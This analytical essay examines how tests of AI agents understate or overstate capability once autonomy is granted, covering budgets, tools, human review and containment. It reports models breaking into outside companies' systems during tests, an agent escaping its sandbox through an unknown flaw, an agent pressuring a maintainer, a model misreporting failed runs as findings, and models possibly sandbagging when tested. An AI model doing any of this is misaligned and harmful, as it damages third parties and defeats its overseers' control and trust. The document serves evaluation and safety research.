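In the invented model, moving the agent from propose-only to unattended work raised its score by 0.6. If the rise had been below 0.2, the danger rule would never have reversed itself, and the trust rule would have put every shop's agent at the same level. How much the circularity matters in practice therefore depends on how far, and in which direction, autonomy changes what real systems do.

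Few experiments measure this directly, because an autonomy grant usually changes several things at once and researchers tend to vary the ones that are easy to vary. One way to separate these changes is to ask whether the shop could make each one while a programmer still approved every edit to the code. The shop could give the agent ten times the computing budget, a better search tool or a folder of notes on old repairs without letting it change the live shop by itself, so these are resources. They usually come with autonomy, since few people want to approve every step of an overnight run, but a company can provide them separately. Human approval and the length of unattended work are part of autonomy itself, because they determine how much the agent does without a person's agreement. Some tools involve both. For example, a release tool that requires a programmer's signature is a resource,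 but the shop would also be granting autonomy if it removed that requirement.

### Computing budget

The best measurements concern computing budgets. *More compute, more capability* describes experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Most agent tests cap how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write, and report one score at that cap. AISI raised the cap from low to high and recorded how many tasks each agent solved, how reliably and efficiently it solved them, and how hard the hardest one was.

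| Tasks | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro) | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Up to 5 million | Performance rose about 22% |
| Narrow hacking tasks | From 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 |
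| Health care (HealthBench) | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain for any model |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI used a probability of 80%. With a budget twenty times larger, the horizon was about seven times longer.

Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails one of them may only have run out of tokens. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship has a lot of scatter,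 and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A test with a token cap that was adequate for last year's agent may therefore understate what this year's agent can do by much more. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

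HealthBench is the exception, and it helps explain the other results. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, and little when feedback is weak or absent. The shop's agent can run the payment tests after each attempted repair, so more tokens may well produce more repairs. It has no such test for whether an apology to an overcharged customer has the right tone.

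The need for a check is clearest when an agent spends its budget on several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and five attempts, this is about 83%. But the shop benefits only if something picks out a successful attempt. If the agent releases one at random, its success rate is still 30%. This is less of a problem for a hacker, because a successful break-in is usually easy to recognise.

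These results support premise 1 only in part. AISI varied the agents' budgets but not the level of human review, since no programmer approved the agents' steps at low or high budgets. In practice, a long run still gives an agent autonomy, because it contains more actions than anyone is likely to approve one by one. But the manager of the shop can easily learn something before granting any autonomy. The propose-only agent had a few minutes per fault, and the manager can give it several hours on the same faults while a programmer continues to make every change.

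### Tools and scaffolds

Researchers were measuring such gains before agents could run for hours. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements that developers had made to models after their initial training, such as teaching them to use tools or wrapping them in scaffolds. The improvements had been tested on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted them all into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

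1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with an amount of computing $C$, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance $p^*$ with the improvement.
3. Estimate the amount of training computing $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide to get the gain, $C'/C$.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much as training the model with five times as much computing. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the gain from tool use was above 20. Most of the improvements in the review had gains above 5.

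Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as useful overall as a much larger one. Two of the gains are also hard to attribute to autonomy alone. Toolformer needed extra training to use its tools, so the model itself changed. The agent scaffold in the review needed no extra training and had a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark, but it made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce, so some of that gain may come from the larger computing budget.

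A more recent benchmark, ShellBench, compares models across different software environments, which determine what data and tools an agent can access and what actions it can take. Its everyday tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts and occasional phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in an environment called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model usually affected results more than the environment did, but the environment made a bigger difference for stronger models than for weaker ones.

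An 18-point difference with the model held fixed is large, but the better environment may not have given the agent more freedom. It may have suited the model better without being more permissive. For the shop, this means a test in the wrong environment may greatly understate an agent's ability, and may even make the worse of two agents look better.

The model and its tools often both change between published scores, so an improvement can't be credited to either one alone. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. The best agent completed 2.5% of them when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but the update introduced stronger scaffolding along with the newer models.

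Generous resources are also not enough for every task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of time on specialised chips, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test included no comparison with a smaller budget, so it doesn't show how much the budget helped, but it is a reason to doubt that a failing agent only needs more resources.

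### Memory

Memory could matter more to the circularity than any other resource, because it may let an agent acquire abilities on the job that no earlier test could have found. The review by Davidson and colleagues reports a very large gain from one memory technique, above 43 on one dataset and lower on others. That technique lets a model look up passages similar to the one it is reading, which is closer to consulting a library than to learning from experience.

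A benchmark built on the board game *Earthborne Rangers* tests learning more directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has each model play the game ten times in a row. The first eight games are for practice, and the model's result is its better score from the last two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models improved with practice.

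Scores have since risen, and with the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI began to see models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best humans. A high score after eight practice games might come from the practice, or the model might have played just as well in its first game. Telling which requires comparing the same model's early and late games, as in the test proposed earlier, which compares the shop's agent with and without its notes.

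The July result gives reason to doubt that months of autonomous work automatically make an agent more capable, though it comes from a single board game and can't show whether a maintenance agent would learn how a payment provider behaves. If such work doesn't make an agent more capable, most of the extra capability it shows once granted autonomy was there beforehand, and a better test could have found it.

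### Longer unattended runs

The main evidence on unattended work is Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents. Its best-known finding is that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The finding is for the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand was longer. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th barely changed.

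Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and a more ambitious project takes longer. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users doubled in about a month and people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, neither of which affects what the model can do.

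Experienced users also let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. This seems to reflect growing trust, though part of the difference may come from users changing a default setting that required approval. Both findings describe how much autonomy people gave the agent, but they don't show that it became more capable as a result.

The finding that comes closest to showing that autonomy raises capability is from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while people intervened less often. Less frequent intervention is only one of several possible explanations for the improvement.

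The most obvious explanation is that the agent improved. Anthropic released new models and changed the product during those months, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. In that case the success caused the fall in interventions. The staff may also have learned to write better instructions, which would have improved both figures. The two figures also cover different work, since the success rate is for the hardest category of task and the interventions are averaged over all sessions. Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether each had succeeded, so a change in how it judged could also have contributed.

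### Why the overhang has no known size

Anthropic takes these findings as evidence of a deployment overhang. It argues partly that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas new models would have produced sudden jumps if capability were the only cause. This is reasonable evidence that something besides new models contributed to the growth. It is weaker evidence that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were given, because product improvements could also produce smooth growth, as could users switching to new models at different times. Anthropic's figure also plots a seven-day average, which would soften any jump.

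METR's tests gave an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, about seven times the 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. If the two figures are comparable, people were using about a seventh of the autonomy available.

But METR's hours measure the difficulty of the task, not the model's running time. Suppose the shop's agent takes 20 minutes over a repair that would take a programmer five hours. METR would count that as a five-hour task, and Anthropic would record it as a 20-minute turn. The two numbers would differ by a factor of 15 even if there were no overhang.

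METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, and few companies would let an agent release payment software at that level of reliability. Measuring the overhang would require finding the least supervision under which an agent still does acceptable work, and comparing that with the supervision people actually give it on the same tasks.

### Human approval

Acting without human approval is the plainest form of autonomy and seems to be the least studied by experiment. Published experiments seem to be rare, so the evidence on how much people contribute is indirect. The shop could run its own experiment with one model and fifty faults. It would keep the tools and token budget the same, and decide at random which faults the agent repairs alone and which it repairs with a programmer approving each step.

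The largest body of evidence is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study also rated each user's expertise in the task. Sessions with novices reached verified success (backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate expertise or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success was 4% with novices and 15% with experts.

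The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, but it is still observational. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. But if even half of the difference is real, a good part of what looks like the agent's performance comes from the user. A team whose best programmer has supervised the agent for three months should expect worse results from the agent alone.

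The same data show how usage logs can mislead. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice, so longer chains of independent action went together with more success. The reason could be that experts give clearer instructions, which improve the results and also let Claude work alone for longer. A manager who looked only at the logs might conclude instead that the agent does better because it is left alone for longer.

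Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that each carried out a research project after people had chosen only the broad theme. Their papers scored higher than human ones for rigour, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The agents tended towards small variations on existing benchmarks. This suggests that people contribute most when choosing what to work on. But the study didn't compare the agents with the same agents under closer direction, so it doesn't show how much the lack of direction hurt their work.

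### Why a test gives a lower bound

If extra resources can raise a score by this much, a test can establish only a lower bound on capability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A system that completes a task has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt, scaffold or set of tools. Testers have no principled way to know that they have found the best ones.

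Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. In the original test, it exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating the first result as an upper limit would have underestimated the model by a factor of 14 or more.

They also point out that a system may learn missing skills from its prompt or surroundings while it works, so failing at every part of a dangerous task is weak evidence that it could not manage the whole. A system that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly, which would make the result too low even if the test reproduced the deployment configuration exactly.

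The argument is sound, but it is about absolute capability, or what a system could do under the best conditions anyone might find. A test may give no lower bound on what the system will do in a particular job. If the shop's agent repairs a fault using a tool that it won't have in the live shop, the test proves that it can make such repairs, but not that it will make them there. A success rate is an even less reliable lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart themselves note that a score of 60% on a standard set of questions predicts performance only on similar questions, and that real tasks don't come from a standard set. They mostly worry that real conditions will bring out more ability than the test did, but real conditions can also bring out less.

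### When tests overstate

A test overstates what a system will do on the job if it gives the system more latitude or resources than the job does. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, agents in the updated Remote Labor Index had up to 24 hours of computing per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised its work. This is a sensible way to test what agents can do, but a design studio that gave its agent an hour and no reviewer should expect fewer acceptable projects than the index implies.

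An agent that works alone in a test often has more freedom than it will have with customers. In Anthropic's February study, which sampled nearly a million tool calls on its public API, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and about 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

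Easier tasks are the other common cause of overstatement. To avoid them, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real work from Epoch AI, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

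Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so Hong and colleagues don't treat meeting 65% of the requirements as being two thirds of the way to automation. A draft that meets 65% of them can save a colleague time in an approval setting, but in an unattended setting it goes out with the other 35% missing. Fable 5.1 did pass one simple charting task, producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

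In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra made the mistake that AISI warns testers about. It had to run a small experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of repeating the test in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top benchmark score was therefore not proof that a model could do this work alone.

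Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do: designers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems instead of human workers, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. The focus on easily graded tasks also affects METR's time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on some tasks but remained weaker on those that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

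OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that benchmarks overestimate what AI can do in real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A year earlier, METR had already estimated from its tests that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of estimating human time all differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, nevertheless takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in real work. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some jobs than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code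 for the systems that serve its models.

These findings don't contradict AISI's. Tasks that a computer can check are the easiest to turn into a benchmark, and they also benefit most from giving an agent extra computing. A benchmark with a low token cap can therefore understate how well an agent will do on long tasks of the same kind and overstate how well it will do on tasks that need judgment. The shop's fifty old faults all come with tests that show whether a repair worked. With a larger token budget, the agent might repair far more of them and still be poor at deciding which of tonight's complaints are real faults.

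### The exact condition for understatement

Let $T$ be the agent's success rate in the pre-grant evaluation and $S$ its success rate at work after the grant. The evaluation and the job differ in three main ways, which the shop can imagine changing one after another. First it replaces the test tasks with real ones, which lowers the success rate by $D$. Then it removes whatever human help the agent had in the test, which lowers it by $H$. Finally it adds the tools, computing, memory and freedom that come with the grant, which raises it by $G$. So

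$$S = T - D - H + G,$$

and the evaluation understates the agent's performance exactly when

$$G > D + H.$$

Any of the three can be negative. $H$ is negative if the programmer's interference did more harm than good, and $G$ is negative if the job provides less than the test did. The size of each, but not the total, also depends on the order of the changes, because a larger budget may help less on messy real faults than on tidy old ones.

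Suppose the agent repaired 70% of the test faults with a programmer correcting it. At work, its repair rate falls by 15 points because the faults are real, and by another 20 because the programmer is gone. If the longer runs and better tools that come with autonomy add 25 points, the agent will repair 60% of faults at work, and the evaluation will have overstated its performance by 10 points. If they add 45 points, it will repair 80%, and the evaluation will have understated its performance by 10 points.

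AISI's experiments kept the tasks the same and involved no human help, so $D$ and $H$ were both zero. Under those conditions, an evaluation understates what the agent can do on the job whenever the job allows a larger budget and the score was still rising at the test's cap. On HealthBench the score had stopped rising, so a larger budget would have made no difference and $G$ was also zero. Some grants only reduce review, without adding tools, time or computing. For these grants, $G$ is likely to be small, and a record of supervised work will overstate what the agent does alone if its supervisors helped.

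Harmful abilities usually meet the condition more easily. A programmer who read every change wouldn't have helped the agent copy card numbers and would probably have stopped it, so removing the review makes the theft easier and $H$ is negative. $G$ may also be large, since the live shop contains real card numbers and the test machine doesn't. An evaluation can still overstate the danger if testers push the agent further than it will ever be pushed on the job. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers versions of a model without safety training, or letting them train the model specifically for the dangerous task, and an agent altered in either way may do things that the one in the shop would not.

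## Testing a system in its deployment configuration

The most direct way out of the circle is to test a system in the setting where it will work. If the shop is considering letting its agent work unattended, the manager can build a copy of the unattended setting and measure the agent there, instead of relying on three months of suggestions.

In the invented model with three levels of autonomy, neither rule causes trouble if the manager knows the score at the proposed level, which a test on the copy would provide. If the copy matches the deployment configuration perfectly, $G$ and $H$ are zero in the equation $S = T - D - H + G$, because the agent has the job's resources during the test and gets no more human help than it will get at work. The only remaining correction is $D$, the difference between test tasks and real ones.

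### Building the copy

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the intended configuration: model version, tools, memory, computing budget, permissions and human review.
2. Reproduce each part of it in the test.
3. Set tasks that last as long as the real ones.
4. Raise the computing budget until the results level off.
5. Add a margin for improvements that may come after the test.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a standard form for the written description, which they call an operational envelope. It lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and its level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan and must never tell customers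 that it has reported them. Higher levels of autonomy require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, which Tuan and Sanyal present as a design choice, not a proven result. Their form has no entry for memory or computing budget, so the shop would have to add both.

Some failures in the test will come from the copy rather than the agent. In 2024, when agents often failed for trivial reasons, one approach evaluators took was to sort failures by cause. If a tool was broken or the prompt was missing half its instructions, testers fixed the problem or counted the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult idea, they tried to help it on practice tasks but counted the failure in the final test. They had more discretion over habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the agent runs out of tokens.

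Fixing a broken tool for the test makes sense when the question is how dangerous the agent could be, because someone may later fix the tool in the live shop. But it can mislead a manager who wants to know how useful the agent will be. If the tool is also broken in the live shop, the manager should either leave it broken in the test or fix it in both places.

### How large a budget is enough

An agent's score depends on its token budget, so AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which shows the score at each budget. Suppose the shop's agent repairs 20 of the 50 old faults with 1 million tokens per fault, 29 with 2 million, 35 with 4 million, and 38 with 8 or 16 million. A test capped at 1 million tokens per fault would give a success rate of 40%, but the curve levels off at 76%.

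AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger token budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. In the example, 8 million tokens would be enough. With a smaller budget, the manager can't tell an agent that lacks the ability from one that has run out of tokens.

The curve can rise again after a flat stretch. Longer tasks need more tokens, so if each fault in a set took a programmer either ten minutes or a week, the curve would rise, stay flat and then rise again. Models needed budgets of 10 million tokens or more to solve about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and the newest models improved further above 100 million.

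Large token budgets are also expensive to test. AISI plotted how far models got through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as they spent more tokens. For three of the models, it had 15 runs per model at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million, so the evidence is thinnest at the high budgets. AISI is developing ways to forecast those results from cheaper runs, but a forecast based on the flat part of a curve could miss a later rise.

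If the shop will pay for 2 million tokens per fault, the manager needs only the score at 2 million to judge usefulness. For harmful abilities, it is safer to keep testing with more tokens until the curve levels off, because tokens are getting cheaper and the shop may raise the budget later without thinking of it as a decision about danger.

Even a complete curve covers only the tools and prompts the agent had on the day of the test. The margin accounts for later improvements to them. If a harmful ability scores 0.42 on the test and the shop expects better tools to add up to 0.1, it should treat the ability as 0.52, which is over its limit of 0.5. Nobody has a principled way to set the margin, but the shop could ask a second team to beat the first team's result and see how much higher it scores.

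Some developers take precautions before a test has proved a danger. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out this level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards to match. Both criteria describe a model working with a lot of autonomy, so a test in which people guided each step couldn't have determined whether Astra met them.

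### Simulated surroundings

An agent's surroundings are part of its configuration, and some are easy to copy. The shop can put its code on an isolated machine with invented customers and fake card numbers. Testers can also use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes one such test suite. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the suite's easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but on none at the top level.

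People and organisations that react to the agent are harder to copy in a test. AISI noted in 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent that succeeds there while setting off alarms might fail against a company whose staff respond to them.

It is also hard to think of every situation the copy should contain. Tuan and Sanyal had language models write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, banking, insurance and health care, and checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements. Their method, which gives the model a structured description of the industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented users. Even the better method left about half the requirements untested, and a shop's customers can cause trouble that no rule mentions.

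### Shadow running

Shadow running tests a system on real cases instead of invented ones. The system decides what to do in each case, but its decisions take no effect while people or an older system continue to do the work.

Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese commercial bank, where it screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a badly configured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would have been legally liable for a missed match. This is one anecdote, but it shows the value of testing with real cases, since a tester who invented the names might have left out the accents too.

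Screening suits shadow running because each case needs one decision, and someone can check it against the list. A repair takes many decisions, and each one changes what the agent sees next. Suppose the shop's agent, running in shadow, decides to restart the payment service, while the programmer on duty undoes yesterday's update. The shop learns what happened after the update was undone, but not whether a restart would have worked. From then on, the agent sees the results of the programmer's repair instead of its own.

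If the agent and the programmer choose the same action 90% of the time, independently at each step, they will agree on every step of a twenty-step repair only about 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. For the other 88% of repairs, the shadow record shows where the agent would have acted differently from the programmer, but not how the agent's own repair would have ended.

The shop could copy the live system each evening and let the agent finish its own repairs on the copy. The faults would be real, and the agent would see the results of its actions inside the software. But no customer would complain about a bad repair, and the payment provider would not respond to it.

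### Real effects or a different configuration

Testing an autonomous system in its deployment configuration means letting it take actions that have real effects without prior approval, so running the test already means granting the system autonomy. A test that prevents real effects uses a different configuration from the one that will be deployed.

For the maintenance agent, the first option is a night of unattended work on the live shop. This gives the manager exactly the evidence needed for the decision, but any wrong charges go to real customers. The second option is a night on an isolated copy of the shop, which loses some of that evidence, more for some parts of the job than for others.

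| Part of the job | What the shop can copy | What the copy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tools | The same code and tools on an isolated machine | Very little |
| Fault reports | Last month's reports in their original order | New faults that customers would report after the agent's changes |
| Card payments | False cards and a practice version of the provider's service | The provider's odd behaviour and any real card numbers |
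| Customers | People or models playing customers | How real customers respond |
| Release credentials | Credentials that work only in the copy | Any effect on the live shop |

The missing parts matter little for an ordinary repair, because the code is the same and the shop's own tests show whether the repair works. They matter more if the agent must notice that the provider has started to reject valid cards, because the practice version may never do that.

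A manager testing for harmful conduct learns something important, without any loss to customers, if the agent copies the false card numbers to an outside address. The manager learns less if the agent leaves the numbers alone, partly because models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

The shop can reduce the dilemma but not eliminate it. A programmer could approve only the riskiest actions during a live test, but the test would then measure the agent with human help. The shop could also limit the live test to a few orders, but that would already grant the agent autonomy on a small scale and begin a staged release.

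### When a test became a grant

In 2026 several developers granted such autonomy by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

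The error gave the models an affordance nobody had decided to give them. Their actions then had real effects without human approval, just as they would after a deliberate grant. The accident was worse in one respect, because nobody knew there was anything to watch. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

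Anthropic also learned things from the incidents that it had not learned from its contained tests. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the intended limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The transcripts also give good reason to run long tests. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Mythos 5 had settled on its harmful plan by its 67th action, but Claude Opus 4.7 first came across an outside company's system around its 1,816th. A test that stopped after a thousand actions would have missed the second case.

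These models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is usual in hacking tests, so Anthropic checked what some of those safeguards would have done. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. This reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but mostly failed to block the third. A company that wants to know how safe auto mode is has to test the agent and its reviewer together, because testing the agent alone would overstate the risk in the first two cases, and assuming that the reviewer always works would understate it in the third.

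Anthropic has since turned the incidents into simulated scenarios, which it now uses routinely before releasing a model. In the hacking scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't predict how often the models would do such things in ordinary use, because another AI system runs the scenario and actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside the test. The simulations are safer than the incidents they imitate, but their configuration again differs from the one used in deployment.

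Meta had a similar accident. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that an error by the tester Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, which the model used to break into another company's systems. A person familiar with the matter told Gold that some tests allow limited internet access to imitate real threats, and that tests have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes. If that is right, making tests realistic also makes it more likely that models will be given access by accident. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so these cases may reflect one tester's mistakes more than the state of the field.

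Containment can also fail without a mistake in the setup. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that in an earlier case at OpenAI, an agent got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The testers had limited the agent's contextual capability, but internet access was within its reachable capability.

AISI deliberately chose the first side of the dilemma. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise so that they could work under the conditions a capable attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases people's vigilance had prevented it,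 and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest tests and now requires testers to justify internet access each time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced in October that AISI could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. The dilemma remains, because tighter limits make a test less like the conditions it imitates, but AISI must now decide how much autonomy to grant in each test.

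### A test that gave more than intended

A setup error can distort a test even when the test stays contained. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI describes its hardest simulated company network so far, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. However, the models mistakenly started with more access than AISI intended, though still without login details. AISI had disabled internet access, so the extra access affected only the simulation.

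The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had unintended help and didn't have to break in from outside, so the results are a lower bound only on what they can do once inside such a network. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting inside and outside the network separately.

Other parts of the configuration also affected the result in different directions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the simulation left out, including staff who respond to attacks, real users and the cloud services most companies use. The models' own safeguards were off. These conditions may make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company. But AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could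 improve their results.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million tokens, the higher of the two budgets in AISI's earlier comparison of time horizons, would have cut off at least half of the runs.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and the new models solved it the first time AISI used it. A test that a model passes every time can't show how much more the model can do, so AISI will need a harder one. An organization that spends five months copying its own systems to test agents may find that better agents have been released in the meantime.

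### Too many configurations

The shop has one configuration to test, but the developer of its agent has thousands of customers. Suppose they can choose among four models, three standard prompts, three budgets and three kinds of review, and can switch six tools on or off. That makes

$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2^6 = 6{,}912$$

configurations. Testing each for one night would take nearly 19 years on a single machine. A developer could use many machines, or cover every pair of choices in far fewer runs, but some dangers may need three or four choices together. Customers also write their own prompts and connect their own tools, so the real list has no end.

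The essay *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* argues that many deployment settings are stranger than those in a clean test. People run coding agents overnight in a loop that repeats the same instruction until the task is done. They write prompts that put a model under heavy pressure to succeed, and they sometimes leave it with access the task doesn't need. The software that runs a model can also go wrong. One fault made Google's Gemini models repeat themselves until their tokens ran out, and in some configurations it affected 3–5% of simultaneous requests. A test that avoids such faults leaves out conditions that can occur in deployment.

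The company that will use the agent knows its own prompts and tools, which is a reason to let it run the final test of usefulness. But it may not have the skill to test for rare dangers, and the developer can't run those tests for every customer.

### Changes after approval

A configuration rarely stays the same after the shop approves it. The developer updates the model, a programmer adds a search tool, or a manager raises the token budget. After enough small changes, the shop is running a different agent from the one that was tested.

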